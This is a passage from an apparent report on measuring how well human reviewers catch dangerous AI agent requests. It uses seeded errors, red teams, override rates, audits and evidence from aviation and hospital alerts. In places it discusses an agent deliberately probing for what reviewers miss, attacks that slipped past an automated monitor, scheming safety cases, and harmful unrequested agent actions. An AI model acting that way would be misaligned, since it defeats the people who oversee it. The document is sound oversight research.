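Red teams succeeded in about 95% of trials at airports and 2.5% at nuclear plants. These rates can't be used to compare the guards with the screeners, because the nuclear guards know when an exercise is under way and watch for it, and the two programmes count different things as success.

After the airport tests, US officials said that such numbers "never look good out of context". Their agency had an obvious motive for saying so, but the remark is partly right, because a red team looks for weak points and retries the ones it finds. Its attempts are therefore not a sample of the failures that occur in ordinary work.

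Suppose a red team makes 30 attempts at the approval desk and 18 get through, a success rate of 60%. Suppose also that the kinds of request it used make up 5% of the real dangerous requests, and that reviewers miss 4% of the others. The real miss rate is then

0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 4% = 6.8%

The desk would accept about 7 dangerous requests a year, but a company that mistook 60% for the miss rate would expect 60. A second team with more time might have reached 80% against the same reviewers.

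A red team's failure to get anything past the reviewers is equally hard to interpret. If the reviewers catch all 30 attempts, they may be excellent or the team may have been unimaginative. Thirty catches in a row would support a 90% catch rate if the attempts were a random sample of the failures the safety case covers, but a red team's attempts are not.

The red team's figure is more relevant if the safety case has to cover an agent that deliberately tries to get harmful requests approved. Like the red team, such an agent could look for what reviewers miss, so an average over accidental failures would be too optimistic. Claims about accidents and about deliberate attempts therefore need separate evidence.

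Red teams are most useful for describing new kinds of failure. The company can then write seeded requests of that kind, measure how often reviewers catch them, and estimate from its logs how often real ones occur.

### Choosing and writing the seeds

Researchers who test AI reviewers of scientific papers have already developed ways to vary planted errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) sorts them by kind, such as a number that contradicts a table or a reversed conclusion. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) also grades them by subtlety. The strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors, while the weakest missed nearly all errors, even the blatant ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), the best system caught 71 of 100 planted errors and all the systems together caught 93. In the seven that every system missed, Litvak had deleted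 something from the paper.

The approval desk can arrange its seeded errors in a grid by type of failure, severity, and where the reviewer could see the danger. The table shows invented results for 400 seeds, as the number caught out of the number seeded.

| Effect of the request | Danger visible on the request screen | Danger visible one click away | Danger visible only in another system |
|---|---|---|---|
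| Destroys a few records | 40 of 40 | 23 of 24 | 14 of 16 |
| Destroys many records | 60 of 60 | 35 of 36 | 21 of 24 |
| Sends a few records outside | 39 of 40 | 22 of 24 | 11 of 16 |
| Sends many records outside | 59 of 60 | 34 of 36 | 18 of 24 |
| Total | 198 of 200 (99%) | 114 of 120 (95%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |

The reviewers caught 376 of the 400 seeds, or 94%. But that average depends on the mix. If 40% of the real dangerous requests were visible only in another system, and 30% fell into each of the other two columns, the catch rate would be

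0.3 × 99% + 0.3 × 95% + 0.4 × 80% ≈ 90%

The desk would then accept 10 dangerous requests a year instead of 6, so the company should report the rates by column and combine them using its best estimate of the real mix. Single cells are too small for this. A result of 11 out of 16 is consistent with a true rate from about 41% to 89%, so the company can use such a result only to decide where to look next.

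People who built neither the agent nor the filter should write the seeds. Several writers are better than one, because reviewers can learn to recognise one person's habits. Each seed has to pass the filter first, and a second person should confirm that the request would be dangerous. To check whether the seeds stand out, the company can mix them with real dangerous requests from its records and ask employees who don't work at the desk to pick out the seeds. If they do much better than chance, the writers have to start again.

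A seed must also do no harm when a reviewer accepts it. Anthropic's study ensured this by changing only the text that the testers saw. At the desk, the system could treat a seed like any other request until the reviewer decides, then discard it. Seeds should refer to invented customers, so that the agent can't destroy or send out real data if the discard step fails. Engineers should try that step with no reviewers present before the test goes live. Someone on each shift who isn't a reviewer needs the list of seeds, to keep a false alarm from becoming an emergency and to confirm that a real danger is not a test.

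*Stop Pressing 1*, Sabri's poster at the security conference DEF CON, describes open-source software for tests of this kind. The software plants misbehaviour in an agent's requests and asks the operator to write down what each request will do before approving it. It then compares that prediction with what the agent did, without relying on the agent's own description. It also counts how often operators flag clean requests, which the desk needs for its 1% limit on false alarms.

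### How many seeds to use

With one seed per 500 requests, the desk would get 400 seeds a year. If the reviewers catch 95% of them, the standard error, which measures how far the result is likely to be off by chance, is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 400) ≈ 0.011

or about 1.1 percentage points. The true catch rate on requests like the seeds would probably lie between 93% and 97%, which corresponds to between 3 and 7 accepted dangerous requests a year.

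These 400 seeds join the 100 real dangerous requests, so reviewers see dangerous items five times as often as before. The prevalence effect suggests that they will then catch a larger share, so the test would overestimate the catch rate of reviewers working without seeds. Using fewer seeds would change reviewers' behavior less but give a less precise estimate.

| Seeding rate | Seeds a year | Standard error at a 95% catch rate | Dangerous items compared with before | Each reviewer meets one about every |
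|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No measurement | The same | 12.5 working days |
| 1 per 2,000 | 100 | 2.2 points | 2 times as many | 6 working days |
| 1 per 1,000 | 200 | 1.5 points | 3 times as many | 4 working days |
| 1 per 500 | 400 | 1.1 points | 5 times as many | 2.5 working days |
| 1 per 100 | 2,000 | 0.5 points | 21 times as many | Half a working day |

The company could seed errors at one per 500 in one year and one per 2,000 in another, then compare the catch rates. But chance alone could make the catch rates differ by nearly 5 percentage points, so the comparison would reveal only a large effect.

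A better solution is to seed errors permanently, as airports do. The measured rate then describes the desk as it normally runs, and the company may count the extra vigilance as a benefit. The safety case has to state the seeding rate as a condition of the claim. If a manager later ends the programme, the claim loses its evidence. The benefit may also be smaller for real dangers that don't resemble the seeds, because reviewers who get feedback on 400 examples a year learn to look for those examples.

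### Consent and fair treatment

The company should tell its reviewers that seeded requests will appear, what it will record, who will see individual results and what will happen after a miss. It needn't tell them when the requests will appear or what kind they will be. The Boston radiologists had agreed to take part in a study, and none of them reported noticing an inserted case, so general consent doesn't have to spoil a test.

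A single miss should have no consequences for the reviewer. Each of the five reviewers would see about 80 seeds a year, fewer than the 100 needed for a reliable airport screener score. A reviewer who catches 95% of seeds would miss 4 a year on average, but could easily miss 1 or 7 by chance. After a miss, the company should first ask whether the screen showed the danger and whether the reviewer had time to look. The inspector general's office similarly examined technology and procedures as well as people.

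A recent covert test with heavy penalties caused a dispute. In 2026, the organisers of ICML, a machine learning conference, hid marks in the papers they sent to reviewers, to find out who had broken a ban on using language models for reviewing. They flagged about 800 reviews, checked each one by hand, and rejected about 500 papers whose authors included the offending reviewers. *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, an essay on the episode, calls it absurd, while the organisers argued that firm action protects trust. Checking every case by hand was fair, and the reviewers knew which rule applied to them. But people can choose to obey a ban, whereas even conscientious reviewers can miss a seeded error through a lapse of attention. If reviewers at the approval desk lost their bonuses for missing one, they would have good reason to refuse anything doubtful and to warn each other when a seeded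 error appeared.

### When to stop

Before the first seed appears, the company should write down when the test ends and what would end it early. With 400 seeds, reviewers may miss no more than 12 if the result is to support the 95% claim, so the 24 misses in the grid above would be too many. This limit keeps the chance of passing by luck below 5%, as in a user study. Reviewers who truly catch 97% would pass only a little over half the time, so to pass reliably the company needs reviewers who catch well over 95%.

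An early check protects customers if the reviewers are much worse than expected. The first 50 seeds take about six weeks. If the company halts when reviewers miss seven or more of them, reviewers who catch 95% would trigger a halt only about 1% of the time, and reviewers who catch 80% would trigger it about 90% of the time. The check can only end the test in failure, so it doesn't help mediocre reviewers pass.

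Some events should stop either test immediately, regardless of the count. These include a seeded error that touches real data, a reviewer who approves something dangerous because she thinks it is a test, and a red-team attempt that could reach real customers.

The company needs a temporary measure ready for when it halts the test, because the desk is still unsafe while the agent sends requests to reviewers who have just done badly. The NRC's inspectors require one before they leave a plant. The company could block all exports and deletions until it has found the cause and the reviewers have passed a new test with new seeds.

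## What override rates in the field do and do not show

Seeded errors and red teams take planning and staff, whereas an approval desk records what its reviewers accept and refuse as part of its normal work. The override rate is the share of an AI system's outputs or requests that people reject or change. A company may be tempted to cite this rate as proof that its reviewers are paying attention.

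Suppose the desk's reviewers refuse 3% of requests, or 6,000 a year. If *b* is the base rate of dangerous requests, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

override rate = b × c + (1 − b) × f

At the desk *b* is 1 in 2,000, so the first term cannot exceed 0.05%. If the reviewers went from catching every dangerous request to catching none, the override rate would fall from about 3.05% to about 3.00%, or by about 100 refusals a year. Chance alone moves the yearly count of refusals by about 76 either way, and a new version of the agent could easily move it by more than 100. Reviewers who refused 3% of requests at random would stop about three dangerous ones a year, while careful reviewers could refuse just as many requests and stop 97 dangerous ones.

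The override rate is a good estimate of the false alarm rate. At least 5,900 of the 6,000 refused requests were sound, so the desk wrongly refuses about 3% of sound requests, three times what its claim allows. A very low override rate can also show that the claim is false. Reviewers must refuse at least 95 requests to catch 95 dangerous ones, so if they refused only 60 in a year, they caught at most 60% of the dangerous requests.

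### Prompts, plans and standing permissions

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, and inferred that many do so by reflex. It conceded that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If so, a careful user would also approve nearly all of them.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, which shows that many of them read what it writes. But users have more reasons to reject a plan than a command to list files. They may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach or have thought of a new requirement. The gap between 3% for prompts and 39% for plans could therefore reflect what people were reading as well as how carefully they read it. To separate these explanations, somebody would have to judge how many of the prompts and plans deserved rejection.

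Refusal rates for automated checks have the same problem. At the software company Gusto, the check refuses a command in about 10% of sessions, and Anthropic calls this "evidence it's doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". A check that refused commands at random would produce a similar figure.

The 97% also excludes commands that ran without a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as allowing anything that runs through Python. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

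Some of these users may have taken other precautions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how users escape constant prompts by turning the checks off or by working in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where the agent can do little damage. Skipping prompts is much less dangerous there.

Standing permissions can raise the override rate while making the desk less safe. Suppose the company lets reviewers tick "always allow" for common kinds of request, and half of the 200,000 requests no longer reach them. If the reviewers still refuse 6,000, the override rate doubles from 3% to 6%. But if 30 of the 100 dangerous requests were in the half that skips review, the desk can catch at most 70%. A company should count those 30 as misses, since the safety case relies on a person to stop them.

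### Harm in flagged sessions

Harm that occurred is more relevant to a safety case than override rates are. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in which the automated check reviewed commands. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level.

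These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flagged in each group. Suppose, as an invented example, that 24 in every 100,000 sessions contain serious harm under either arrangement. If the pipeline flags 381 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 1,000 of every 100,000 automated ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, although the risk is the same. If it flags manual sessions more often than automated ones, the true gap is wider than the published one. We can't tell which case applies without the flagging rates.

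Users also chose their own mode, because the automated check was still optional. People working on live systems may prefer to approve each command themselves, as Anthropic recommends for high-stakes changes, and their sessions offer more opportunities for serious harm. But automated sessions tend to run longer, which gives the agent more time to do something harmful and would make the automated check look worse than it is.

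If the grading model has the same blind spots as the automated check, it will miss some of the harm that the check let through. Some sessions with manual approval may also have included standing permissions, so a harmful command in them may have run without a person reviewing it.

The result points in the same direction as the experiment on 1,053 testers, which had no such selection problems, so the automated check may well be safer than the average user. But even an unbiased comparison of harm would not give a catch rate, because it would leave out the dangerous actions that users stopped.

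### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports how Claude Code users' habits differ with experience. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also stopped the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

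Anthropic reads the two trends together as a change of method, although the rise in automatic approval looks like a loss of care. On this reading, beginners check each action beforehand, while experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, noting that even experienced users intervene in fewer than 10% of turns.

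Interruptions could increase without anyone becoming more watchful. Users who approve each command can stop the agent by refusing one, but users who approve everything in advance can only interrupt it, so interruptions should rise as more users switch to automatic approval. If people interrupted 21% of turns under automatic approval and 1% under manual approval, this switch alone would explain the whole rise from 5% to 9%, assuming both kinds of session have the same number of turns. The real difference is probably smaller, so switching probably explains only part of the rise. Anthropic suggests another explanation, that experienced users take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

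The trend may also partly reflect which users stayed. The data covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have differed from the others from the start.

The recorded reasons for interrupting matter more for a backstop claim. A model classified the reasons in a sample of 500,000 interruptions. The most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Other users had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons listed. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) divides the oversight of agents into auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time and steering. Most of these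 interruptions look like steering, and a person can steer an agent well towards the result she wants without being good at catching its failures.

Both readings could be correct for different failures. Someone watching an agent go in the wrong direction for ten minutes has time to stop it. But a single command that deletes a database may finish before anyone has read it, so monitoring can't replace approval there. Replacing approval with monitoring is reasonable for work that people can test and undo, and Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise in this way. The change is much less suitable for an approval desk that handles deletions and exports.

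### Drug-safety alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have studied overrides for longer. When a doctor prescribes electronically, software may warn that the patient is allergic to the drug or that the dose is too high, and the doctor can override the warning by dismissing it. A high override rate might therefore mean that doctors have stopped looking at the warnings, whereas at the approval desk a low rate might mean that reviewers have stopped checking.

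*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. In many of these studies, pharmacists or doctors also reviewed patients' records to judge whether each override had been appropriate, for example because the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. The share judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. Even for drug interaction warnings alone, it ranged from 0% to 95%.

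Two of the studies show that the override rate is misleading on its own. One covered dose alerts in intensive care, and the other, *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, covered alerts about drugs that can be risky for patients with weak kidneys. The table shows each study's results per 100 alerts.

| Out of 100 alerts | Dose alerts in intensive care | Kidney-related alerts for outpatients |
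|---|---|---|
| Doctor overrode it, appropriately | 83 | 23 |
| Doctor overrode it, inappropriately | 10 | 55 |
| Doctor followed it | 7 | 22 |
| Highest possible share of sound alerts followed | 40% | 28% |

The intensive-care doctors overrode 93% of alerts, compared with 78% for the others, but made about a fifth as many inappropriate overrides. The catch rates in the last row are the highest possible among the alerts, because they assume that every followed alert was sound. By that measure, the intensive-care doctors may also have heeded a larger share of the alerts that mattered.

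The kidney figures are rough, because the researchers judged 289 of the 3,221 overrides, made by only 35 prescribers, and the judgements depend on each study's criteria. They still help show whether overrides were appropriate, which the override rate can't, because the researchers examined individual decisions. The same study gives little support for singling out people who override a lot. The heaviest overriders dismissed 95.0% of their alerts, compared with 78.9% for the others in the comparison, but their overrides were appropriate only slightly less often.

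Inappropriate overrides harm patients. Poly and colleagues list five studies that examined adverse drug effects, and all five reported an increase after such overrides.

Even the count of overrides may be wrong. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many doctors who had apparently accepted an alert later entered the same prescription again, so it counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override. The approval desk's log could be misleading in a similar way if the agent resends a refused request and a colleague accepts it, so the company should link such requests and count the final outcome.

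For *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in England instead of relying on logs. The prescribers overrode 69% of 199 alerts. Observation can also capture how a person reached a decision, although people may behave better while being watched.

### Pilots and collision warnings

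In aviation, researchers can compare the response that a safety study assumes with what people do in service. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, that tells pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. Under international standards, pilots should start to respond within five seconds and accelerate at 0.25 g.

The results of safety studies of the collision avoidance system depend heavily on how pilots respond. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) tested one version of the system by simulating 500,000 encounters under various combinations of equipment and pilot response. *TCAS RA not followed* (Blajev and Drozdowski) estimates that TCAS reduces the risk of mid-air collision by a factor of about five, and by more if pilots comply better.

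*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) measured how well pilots comply with TCAS warnings, using a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, which covered over nine million flight hours. The aircraft sends a message to the ground when TCAS issues a warning, so the data included warnings that pilots ignored as well as ones they followed. The two researchers, from Europe's air traffic organisation, EUROCONTROL, analysed the 1,176 first warnings that lasted at least eight seconds.

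The researchers scored the responses by two methods. Method A tests whether the aircraft had reached the required climb or descent rate. Method B tests whether it had done as much as a pilot could have with a five-second delay and the standard acceleration. The figures for manoeuvres in the opposite direction come from a summary of the work, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*.

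| Time after the warning | Followed correctly (A) | Followed correctly (B) | Opposite direction (A) | Opposite direction (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 37.9% | 55.0% | 34% | 1% |
| 12 seconds | 55.1% | 53.7% | 17% | 1% |

Method A can be too strict at eight seconds. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 1,000 feet a minute when the system tells the pilots to descend. If they respond as the standard assumes, the aircraft will be descending at only about 450 feet a minute after eight seconds, but Method A requires at least 1,200. Under Method B, which allows for this, a further 31.4% of pilots were manoeuvring in the right direction at eight seconds but too slowly or too gently. Even so, little more than half responded as assumed. For orders to climb or descend, compliance never exceeded 33% by either method.

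This record is much better evidence than an override rate, because the warning marks when a response is due. But the pilots had a cue, which the approval desk's reviewers don't get. A pilot who fails to follow a warning has also not necessarily missed a danger. *What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) explains that two-thirds of the warnings were orders to level off, which the system can issue even when air traffic controllers have kept the aircraft properly apart. The researchers did not study why pilots failed to comply, and they could not determine whether this reduced safety.

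Pilots may comply poorly partly because warnings are rare. By the first count, an aircraft received a warning about once every 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one roughly every eight years. Drozdowski and Michalski write that airlines regularly use flight recorders to study their own crews more precisely, but typically keep the results private. If AI companies also kept such results private, only the company making the backstop claim could check it.

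### Auditing the requests that reviewers accepted

To estimate a catch rate from ordinary work, a company has to look for misses among the requests its reviewers accepted. The simplest way is a random audit, in which somebody with more time re-examines a sample of those requests.

Suppose the desk's reviewers catch 80 of the 100 dangerous requests a year, leaving 20 among the 194,000 they accept. A random audit of 2,000 accepted requests would find on average

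20 × 2,000 / 194,000 ≈ 0.2

missed requests. More than four times out of five it would find nothing. Finding nothing is consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to about 290 missed requests a year, although the desk receives only about 100 dangerous ones. The clean audit therefore tells the company nothing about its catch rate. To show that no more than 5 had slipped through in a given year, auditors would have to check about 39% of the accepted requests, or 76,000, without finding one.

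Random audits work better for common failures. If an AI system made an error in one customer letter out of 50, an audit of 2,000 letters would include about 40 with errors, enough to estimate how many the reviewers had caught.

Risk-weighted audits concentrate on the accepted requests that are most likely to be dangerous. Suppose 10,000 of the 194,000 involve large exports or deletions, and these contain 15 of the 20 misses. If the company spends 1,500 audits on this group and 500 on the other 184,000, it will find about 2.3 misses on average, 11 times as many as random sampling would find, but it still has about a one in ten chance of finding none.

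To estimate the total number of misses, the company weights each miss it finds by the number of requests that each audit represents. A miss in the high-risk group counts as 10,000 / 1,500, or about 7. A miss in the low-risk group counts as 184,000 / 500 = 368, so finding just one would suggest that the desk misses hundreds of dangerous requests a year. That estimate would be too unstable to use, but the miss would still be a reason to investigate at once. The 500 low-risk audits are worth keeping because they are the company's only protection against being wrong about which requests are risky.

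The company also needs to know how many dangerous requests reviewers caught. This takes less work, because there are only 6,000 refusals to sort through. A random sample of 1,000 refusals would include about 13 of the 80 correct ones.

An auditor can find only what she can recognise. If she looks at the same screen as the reviewer, she may accept the same requests for the same reasons. But she works after the event, so she can check what the command did, whether the archive copy exists and whether any customer complained. She should use that evidence, and she shouldn't know which reviewer accepted the request.

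### Double review and capture-recapture

A company can also have two people separately review the same requests and compare what they catch. Biologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark one catch, release it and count the marked fish in the next.

Suppose the first reviewer finds 40 dangerous requests, the second finds 36, and 32 are on both lists. The first reviewer caught 32 of the second reviewer's 36, or 89%. If those 36 are a fair sample of all the dangerous requests, her 40 must also be about 89% of the total, which gives

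40 × 36 / 32 = 45

dangerous requests. Together the two found 44, so only one seems to have escaped both. The estimated catch rates are 89% and 80%. At the desk's base rate, 45 dangerous requests would come from about 90,000 requests, so the second review takes some 3,000 hours at two minutes each.

The sampling error is only one or two requests, which makes the result look more precise than it is. If there were 15 more dangerous requests that neither reviewer could have recognised, such as deletions whose archive copy had silently failed, the two lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 45, but the true total would be 60. The reviewers' real catch rates would be 67% and 60%, and 16 dangerous requests would have escaped both.

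The bias arises whenever the same requests are hard for both people, even if nobody finds them impossible. In the earlier example of 20 hard requests and 80 easy ones, each reviewer catches 80 of the 100, and both catch about 73 of the same requests. The formula therefore gives a total of about 88 and a catch rate of 91% instead of 80%. It also gives an estimate of about one request missed by both reviewers, when the actual number is 13. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, where the true number is known, the same method would have given an estimate of about 35 dangerous commands that got past both the tester and the automated check, when 110 did.

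Reviewers who specialise can cause the opposite error. If one is good at spotting deletions and the other at spotting exports, their lists overlap little and the estimated total is too high. An overestimate is less dangerous for a safety case, but a company can't assume its estimate is too high, because colleagues with the same training and screen are more likely to share weaknesses.

Capture-recapture is therefore more useful for exposing a poor catch rate than for proving a good one. If two reviewers each find 40 requests and only 20 are the same, each has missed 20 that the other found, which is a problem whatever the total is. The company can make the estimate less optimistic by pairing a reviewer with someone who works from different evidence, such as an auditor who sees what the commands did. It can also seed a known number of errors.

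### Warning signs in ordinary logs

Review time is the clearest of the measures that can show reviewing has deteriorated, though none of them can show that it is good. If a reviewer finishes her 160 requests in an hour and a half, she is spending 34 seconds on each instead of two minutes, and the company can compare that with the time it takes to read the command and the list of records. A few requests left open over lunch can raise the average and hide the problem, so the company should look at the share of requests that reviewers accept faster than anyone could read them.

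Review times should also vary with the request. An export of 50,000 records should take longer than a change of address. If a reviewer spends 15 seconds on each, she probably isn't checking the list. The company can look for the same change within a shift by comparing the first 20 requests with the last 20.

The company can also use override rates to compare reviewers, as long as they handle similar requests. If the desk assigns requests at random, each of the five reviewers gets a comparable mix of about 40,000 a year and should refuse about 1,200 at a 3% refusal rate. Chance would rarely move that number by more than about 70. A reviewer who refuses 200 is working to a different standard from her colleagues. The log can't show whose standard is right, so the company should audit a sample of her acceptances and of theirs before it draws a conclusion.

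Other signs are a growing number of standing permissions, more requests that reviewers refuse once and then accept on the second attempt, and kinds of request that nobody has refused for months. The lack of refusals may only mean that the agent has improved, and seeding a few errors in those kinds of request would show whether reviewers still catch them.

These measures work best if reviewers' pay and appraisals don't depend on them. A reviewer who knows that quick approvals look bad can leave each request open for a minute before clicking, and the company would then lose its warning without the check being any more careful. The company should decide beforehand what level of each measure will trigger an audit or a new test, because a fall in review time of a few seconds a month is easy to explain away.

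## Deciding how much the safety case may count on the person

An assessor has to reduce the test results and logs to one number, the catch rate that the safety case may use in its calculations. A workable rule is to use the lower confidence bound of the measured catch rate, and to apply it only to the failures, people and workload that the company tested, and only to failures that the other safeguards missed.

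The lower confidence bound is the lowest true catch rate that is still plausible given chance. If reviewers caught 93 of 100 dangerous exports, the best estimate of their catch rate is 93%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as low as 87%, which would mean 13 misses per 100 instead of 7. Using the bound means that the company's uncertainty lowers the rate it can claim. Under the rule, 10 catches out of 10 support a claim of 74%. If the company could count the best estimate, they would support a claim of 100%, and it would have little reason to test further.

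The credit given to reviewers should also specify their false alarm rate. Reviewers who refused 3% of sound requests during a test will probably catch fewer bad ones if a manager later tells them to refuse only 1% of sound requests.

### An evidence file for the approval desk

Suppose the company expects 100 dangerous requests a year, made up of 50 mass deletions, 30 exports and 20 overwrites, which replace good customer data with bad. In its safety case, the company claims a catch rate of 97% because people caught 407 of 420 dangerous requests in its tests. The assessor finds three items in the file.

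- **A seeded test.** For nine months the company hid one dangerous request among every 500 in the reviewers' normal work. Outsiders wrote the seeds, and every seed had passed the automated filter. The five reviewers caught 196 of 200 mass deletions and 93 of 100 exports, and they refused 0.8% of sound requests.
- **A workshop.** Twelve engineers spent an hour judging screenshots, knowing that half of them showed dangerous requests. They caught 118 of 120 overwrites. Nobody checked whether the filter would have blocked these overwrites.
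- **The review log.** During the seeded test, reviewers accepted 5% of exports within 15 seconds, which is too fast to read the list of records. In the three months since, that share has risen to 35%. Review times for deletions have not changed.

| Kind of request | Expected a year | Measured catch rate | Catch rate the case may count | Accepted a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass deletions | 50 | 98% | 95.5% | 2 |
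| Exports | 30 | 93% | 57% | 13 |
| Overwrites | 20 | 98% | 0% | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 97% | 65% | 35 |

The company claimed that 3 dangerous requests a year would get through. The assessor should assume 35, which means the desk cuts the danger by a factor of just under 3 instead of the 20 the company needs.

The workshop result gets no credit in the safety case, although it matches the best result in the file, because the participants, the screen and the share of dangerous requests all differed from those at the desk, mostly in ways that made the task easier.

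The agent may have started to send more routine exports, so the log doesn't prove that reviewers now catch fewer dangerous ones. But the company can no longer show that the seeded test reflects how reviewers work in practice, so the assessor treats the 35% as unread and applies the test's catch rate only to the rest, which gives 0.65 × 87% ≈ 57%. This figure is still too high if dangerous exports get quick approvals more often than ordinary ones. She shouldn't average the log with the test, because the log contains no catch rate.

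If an audit explained the fast approvals, the expected number would fall to about 26. If the company then tested overwrites as thoroughly as deletions and got the same result, the number would fall to about 7. Adding up three separate bounds is a little too strict, because the three catch rates are unlikely to all be at their worst at once. A combined calculation would give about 5, which is right at the limit, so the company would still want more seeds or better reviewers.

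The assessor uses a catch rate of zero for overwrites because the company has not yet shown that its reviewers catch any. They would probably stop some, but she has no evidence for choosing a higher rate. She can't use the chemical industry's factor of ten either, since the reviewers have no alarm to respond to, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment achieved a factor of only 1.05. A few weeks of testing with seeded overwrites could replace the zero with a measured rate.

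### Reasons to doubt a good result

A confidence bound accounts for chance but not for flaws in the test. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends working through the entire argument and listing the defeaters at each step. Two members of the review team each took one branch of the argument and then criticised the other's work. Five defeaters are worth asking about in every human backstop claim.

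| Defeater | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| The participants knew what to look for | The exact briefing they received, and seeds hidden in live work |
| The failures were easy | Seeds by several outside writers, results by kind of failure, and proof that staff can't tell seeds from real requests |
| The person and the other safeguards miss the same failures | The catch rate on requests that the current filter passed, including some whose danger shows only in another system |
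| Reviewers lack the time or authority to refuse | Review times at the real volume, and records of refusals that a manager opposed |
| The developer tested its own claim | A pass mark fixed beforehand, seeds and scoring in outside hands, and a list of every test begun, including abandoned ones |

Companies often cite a job description as evidence of a reviewer's authority, but a job description isn't enough. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends checking afterwards whether reviewers could change outcomes, and setting a minimum time budget for important reviews. An assessor can ask for the last five refusals that delayed a project. If the company can't find any, or if a manager reversed all five, a high catch rate in a test where refusing had no consequences for the reviewer won't carry over to real reviews.

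Even an honest developer may design too easy a test of its own claim. Anthropic's work with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, shows one way to reduce the problem. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and told Anthropic which ones had got past its automated check. Anthropic then strengthened the check, and Apollo re-tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The stronger check caught about half of the attacks that the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. A company could do the same with reviewers by having an outsider withhold half of the planted test cases until the company has finished fixing the screen and the training.

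### When the evidence lapses

The outside team's advice on DeepMind's case also covers how long the case stays valid. Developers keep working to give their models more of the abilities that a safety case relies on them not having, so the team wants each case to include a sub-argument about what observed behaviour would make it invalid. A claim about people needs the same kind of sub-argument, because their performance can change without anyone deciding to change it.

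| Change | Why the old catch rate may not hold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New model or agent version | Requests differ in kind, length or persuasiveness | Seed again with requests in the new style |
| New screen or new filter | The reviewers see other cues or other failures | Re-test before the change goes live |
| More than 160 requests per reviewer a day | Less time for each request | Cap the queue, or re-test at the new volume |
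| New reviewer | The claim covered five named people | Test the newcomer before her approvals count |
| New kind of attack or failure | Nobody tested it | Give no credit for it until seeds exist |
| A year without any of these | Skill and attention may have faded | Repeat the test |

A company may update its agent faster than it can test its reviewers. At one seed per 500 requests, it takes about 37 working days to plant the 59 seeds that would support a 95% claim if reviewers miss none. If the company updates the agent every month, the evidence will always be about an older version. Seeding more densely would speed up the test, but reviewers would see danger more often than usual, which would inflate their results. The company could instead mix requests from the old and new versions and ask reviewers to sort them by version. If they can't tell the versions apart, and the mix of requests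 hasn't changed, the old result probably still applies. Otherwise, the company can keep using the old version for exports and deletions until the test is finished.

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), Langer and two colleagues leave open how often human oversight should be re-tested, including whether every system update or change of staff should trigger a new study. A full study each time would be too much, so a safety case should specify in advance which changes require re-testing and scale the testing to the size of the change.

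Continuous seeding can provide one trigger. With 400 seeds a year, the company could check the results every quarter and suspend the claim if reviewers had missed 10 or more of 100. Reviewers who catch 95% would trigger a suspension in about 3% of quarters, and reviewers who had slipped to 85% would do so in about 94%. Smaller drops are much harder to detect. To detect a drop from 95% to 90% reliably, the company would need about 340 seeds before the drop and 340 after it, or about 20 months of seeding.

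### Loss of skill

Small declines matter because long use of AI may weaken the people who check it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, sum up the worry as "oversight degrades the overseer". The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so she is least prepared on the rare occasions when she has to step in. A reviewer who used to clean up customer records by hand knows which deletions look odd. After two years of approving the agent's requests, she may have lost that sense, and a new colleague may never have developed it.

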